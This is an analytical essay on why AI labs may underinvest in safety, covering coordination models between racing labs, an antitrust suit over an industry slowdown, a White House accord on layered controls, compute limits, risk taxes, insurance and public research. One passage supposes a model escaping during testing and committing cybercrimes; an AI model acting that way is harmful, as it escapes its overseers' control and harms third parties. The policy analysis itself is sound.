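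Suppose five firms sell products that are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the amount of safety data halves the cost of accidents. Under Tsoy's formulas, the firms then do 53% more safety training than is best for industry profit, but 3% less than is best when consumers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products are also counted. If the products were closer substitutes, the firms would exceed that second level too.

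But the labs correspond to the provider in this result, not to the firms. The provider does the safety training that all its business customers share. If it charges a flat subscription and has equal bargaining power, it collects half of what an improvement is worth to those customers. When the customers also do their own safety training, the provider does less than would be best for the industry. The customers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains alone. The model covers everyday errors, which become steadily rarer as training data grows, but not catastrophes.

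Commercial pressure does give labs a reason to prevent some large accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that markets are much better at discouraging accidents that hurt customers than those that hurt third parties. If an AI coding agent brought down a client's main computer system, its maker would lose business. If a model escaped during testing and committed a string of cybercrimes, the victims might never have bought anything from the lab. The author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, but this part of the argument rests on older research into product liability. Trout adds that care falls further below the social optimum when buyers can tell less about how safe a product is, and that reputation does less to correct this when there are more competitors.

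The risk of a rare disaster is especially hard for buyers to judge. Suppose one lab runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and a second runs 0.1%. The first has a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe and the second has a 99.5% chance, so a customer who sees five clean years can hardly tell them apart. Everyday errors are easier to compare. If one chatbot gives bad advice in 1% of conversations and another in 0.1%, a thousand conversations with each will produce about ten mistakes from the first and one from the second.

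Markets also rely on learning from failure. Frequent accidents correct a firm's overconfidence and make it costly to put off safety work, as Trout points out. A firm that has never had a catastrophe gets no such correction. If its first one kills everybody, nobody will be left to fix the fault or buy from a safer lab.

People could learn from a catastrophe they survived, and fear of one gives labs another reason to be careful. Trout compares such an event to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that damaged the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry. But labs can free ride on a shared reputation just as they can on shared safety. They therefore have a strong commercial reason to invest in ordinary reliability, a weaker one to prevent large accidents and almost no commercial reason to prevent extinction.

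### What labs do voluntarily

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. It lists market failure among the main obstacles to managing AI risk and says that market dynamics "may" lead companies to do less than would be best for society. It gives the familiar reasons that some harms fall on outsiders and that rivals may release sooner. These reasons explain why a shortfall is likely, but the report doesn't estimate its size.

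Labs voluntarily take some costly precautions. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Many include if-then commitments, such as strengthening security and restricting how people can use a model if it could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. Several companies applied such safeguards that year because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a capability threshold. This is evidence that labs do more than the law requires, but they could still be spending less on safety than society would want.

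Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on whether these voluntary measures work in the long run. Unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. They differ from one another in how often a company must test its models and in whether it would delete a dangerous model or only pause its development. There are no standard external audits, and outsiders have done little to check compliance, partly because most frameworks are recent and companies publish little about how they apply them. Bengio and colleagues cite one study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had kept some much better than others.

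## What could make labs invest more?

Profit-seeking labs might agree among themselves to raise their safety spending to the joint optimum, since they would gain as a group. To get them to the social optimum, a government would have to compel, charge or pay them.

### Agreement among labs

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why coordination is so hard.

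Askell and colleagues argue that labs are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, and all lose a lot if nobody does. Cooperation is also more likely if a lab loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by taking advantage of the others' restraint. To bring these conditions about, the researchers suggest correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding labs that keep to safety standards.

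In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms develops its technology until it stops for good. Further development raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but it also risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Only the more advanced firm adds to this risk. If another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% and carry a 1% risk of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 5%, the firm prefers to stop only if its rival stops too, because otherwise the danger remains and the firm falls behind.

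If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If detection is slow, both firms may race until disaster strikes. With faster detection they always stop eventually, but each wants to stop second, so they overshoot that point by an amount at most proportional to the average delay.

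Trust matters because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both firms race to disaster, and if it is weak, two rational firms almost always stop. In between, either outcome is possible, and faster detection can make things worse at first. A firm that expects to confirm quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that confirmation instead of stopping immediately, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping immediately becomes worthwhile again only once detection is faster still.

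Real labs can also slow down and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady, slower rate, and danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. Racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, keeping pace with safety is the only one when risk is high, and both are equilibria in between. For example, suppose that racing together raises each firm's profits by 20% a year and that safety advances at half the racing speed. Keeping pace then lowers each firm's profit growth by 10 percentage points, so both prefer it if racing carries an annual risk of disaster above roughly 10%. But they may still fail to sustain it, especially if they can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

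These results bear on a common claim that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this is true only when the risk is low. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1 to a side, losing to a safe rival is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −9. If both race, they are equally likely to win. One side's expected payoffs are then:

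| | 5% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It pauses and its rival races | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If the risk is 5%, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. At 20%, racing is better only if the rival races too, which makes the game a stag hunt, where neither side wants to break an agreement as long as it trusts the other to keep it. With these payoffs, the game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 10%, and that threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to a rival.

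A lab will hold back when its rivals do only if the risk of catastrophe is above some threshold, which depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win. If a lab cared only about its market value, and winning would double that value, its threshold would be 50%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, which is enough for a stag hunt only if they fear catastrophe far more than they want to win. Even then, each lab would race if it expected the others to, so each still needs assurance that the others will hold back.

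Competition law may also forbid such an agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. Six days earlier, Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three had publicly agreed. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own or to labs asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

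There are ways to reduce the legal risk. In his essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between labs or at least enable them, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) sets out possible legislation and regulatory guidance. Gan suggests distinguishing standards on safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output. Still, the plaintiffs have a point, because an agreement that suits the labs takes no account of their customers or the public. Even a successful agreement would achieve only what is best for the labs as a group.

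### Rules that bind every lab

A binding rule makes trust between labs less important, because a lab that slows down knows its rivals must too. In Gan's model, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, and restraint by one lab achieves much less than the same limit on all three.

| Limit on computing power for capability research | Rivals' share if one lab adopts it alone | Chance of catastrophe if one lab adopts it | Chance of catastrophe if it binds all three |
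|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals start at 50% and slow down a little, because each now has a better chance of winning the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But the restrained lab achieves less than a third of what a common rule would.

Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge by all three labs would fail, since each would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful because their firms can watch each other and respond, whereas Gan's labs choose a constant pace at the start. Whether a pledge could hold therefore depends largely on how soon labs would notice a rival breaking it. Even a legal limit needs monitoring, because a lab that secretly exceeded it would improve its odds of winning.

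The strictest limit in the table would stretch Gan's takeoff period from 18 months to 69, and governments might not accept a delay that long. If a common rule could add at most 12 months, the best such rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

Requiring more safety research is less effective without a limit on speed. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, using capacity that would otherwise serve customers. If they stayed at 50%, the risk would be about 46% under Gan's formulas, so the extra capability research cancels about a quarter of the benefit. With the same safety requirement and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4%.

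The most prominent recent agreement in the United States also leaves speed alone. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

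- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the text Gan quotes, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The accord contains no penalties and does not limit how fast labs develop AI. Gan concludes that the audits may lower risk by improving safety work but will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as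 much by speeding up. Making the four layers compulsory would not change that. Companies also do not have to publish their audit results, so the accord may do little to help rivals verify each other's restraint.

Another option in Gan's model is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them together, so each would bear the full danger that its own work added. Labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone setting a limit. This works only if labs publish everything immediately, because a delay would give the publishing lab a head start and secret research would restart the race. Foreign rivals could also use the findings.

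Some critics warn that regulation would mainly protect established firms and their profits. Labs' requests for rules don't prove this, because firms may want common rules to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, as Bueno de Mesquita explains in the University of Chicago article. A rule's design is better evidence of whether it would protect established firms. A limit on every lab's speed would hold back the leading labs too, while requirements that only large companies can afford would shield them from new competitors. National rules also leave foreign labs free to race, and Gan assumes that the rule binds every lab to get the 6% figure.

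Gan's common rule gets the labs only to the outcome that is best for them as a group, but a legislature could set a stricter rule that also accounts for everyone else's losses.

### Making labs pay for the risk

A government could instead let labs choose their own precautions but make them pay for the danger they create. Liability is too weak for the largest harms because a lab can't pay more than it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". If a catastrophe would destroy the lab anyway, only a payment made before the harm can influence the lab's choices.

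A tax equal to the expected harm to others could make labs invest more. In the worked example, each lab would pay the probability of catastrophe multiplied by $99 trillion, which is everything at stake except its own $1 trillion. At the 1% risk the labs had accepted, each would owe $990 billion. With the tax, the labs would raise their total safety spending from $23 billion to $69 billion, the social optimum, which would cut the risk to 0.01% and each lab's tax to $9.9 billion.

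A tax on risk could achieve a lot even if assessors can't measure the risk precisely. If they always put it at a tenth of its true value, the labs would still spend $47 billion, well above their joint optimum of $34 billion, and the world's expected loss would fall from $1 trillion to $92 billion. A more serious difficulty is that the tax has to fall when the danger falls. If assessors can't tell which precautions work, labs will spend money on whatever lowers the assessment.

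Compulsory insurance would give this job to companies that lose money when they do it badly. But insurance can also make labs less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. An insurer can charge riskier labs more, monitor them, leave them to pay part of any loss, or refuse to cover a lab that ignores safety standards. Trout expects the greatest benefit for catastrophes that hit people who are not customers, since markets do least to prevent those.

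Insurers have also failed at this. Some have underpriced risks to win business, and others have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Trout therefore proposes a narrow rule that would require the major labs to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, a single specialised insurer owned by the labs it covers would provide the insurance. Each lab would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to monitor the other labs. A lab could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because it would in effect be insuring itself.

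But an insurer can't pay more than it has either. If it holds $100 billion, a 1% annual chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe costs it an expected $1 billion a year, although the expected harm is $1 trillion. It has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $100 billion or kills everyone. Insurance could bring labs closer to the social optimum for large accidents that society would survive. For extinction, the incentive would have to come mostly from a tax on the risk or from direct regulation.

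### Public money and public developers

A government that counts everyone's losses can pay for safety research that labs would not fund, but its money may partly replace theirs. Suppose it spends $15 billion on safety research in the worked example. The labs still stop once total spending reaches $23 billion, so they cut their spending to $8 billion and the danger stays the same. If the government instead pays half the cost of the labs' safety research, each dollar of research costs them 50 cents. Total spending then rises to $30 billion, of which the government again pays $15 billion. To reach the social optimum this way, it would have to pay 99% of the cost.

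The grant achieves nothing in this example because every dollar of safety work is interchangeable. In practice, a government could fund work that labs have little commercial reason to do, such as incident response plans or shutdown mechanisms. Matching payments have a different weakness because labs could claim them for ordinary product improvements. This would be hard to police, since safety and capability research overlap.

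Labs in a race also use some of the benefit of public safety research to move faster. Gan considers what would happen if safety research became 25% more productive, roughly what useful public research might achieve. If labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they would speed up, it would fall only to 66%. Public research would still help, but it would work better alongside a limit on speed.

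A government could also build advanced AI itself, or sponsor a project that puts safety ahead of speed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and make private competitors more cautious. In their analysis, one developer's convincing commitment to go slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too. According to the University of Chicago article, Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach.

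A public project would also add a competitor, and the same researchers find that adding firms makes the race more dangerous. To help, the project would have to stay cautious when it fell behind, but a government afraid of losing to another country might order it to hurry. Gan's results suggest that private rivals would slow only partly even if the project did stay cautious. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough support to pursue both safety and capability.
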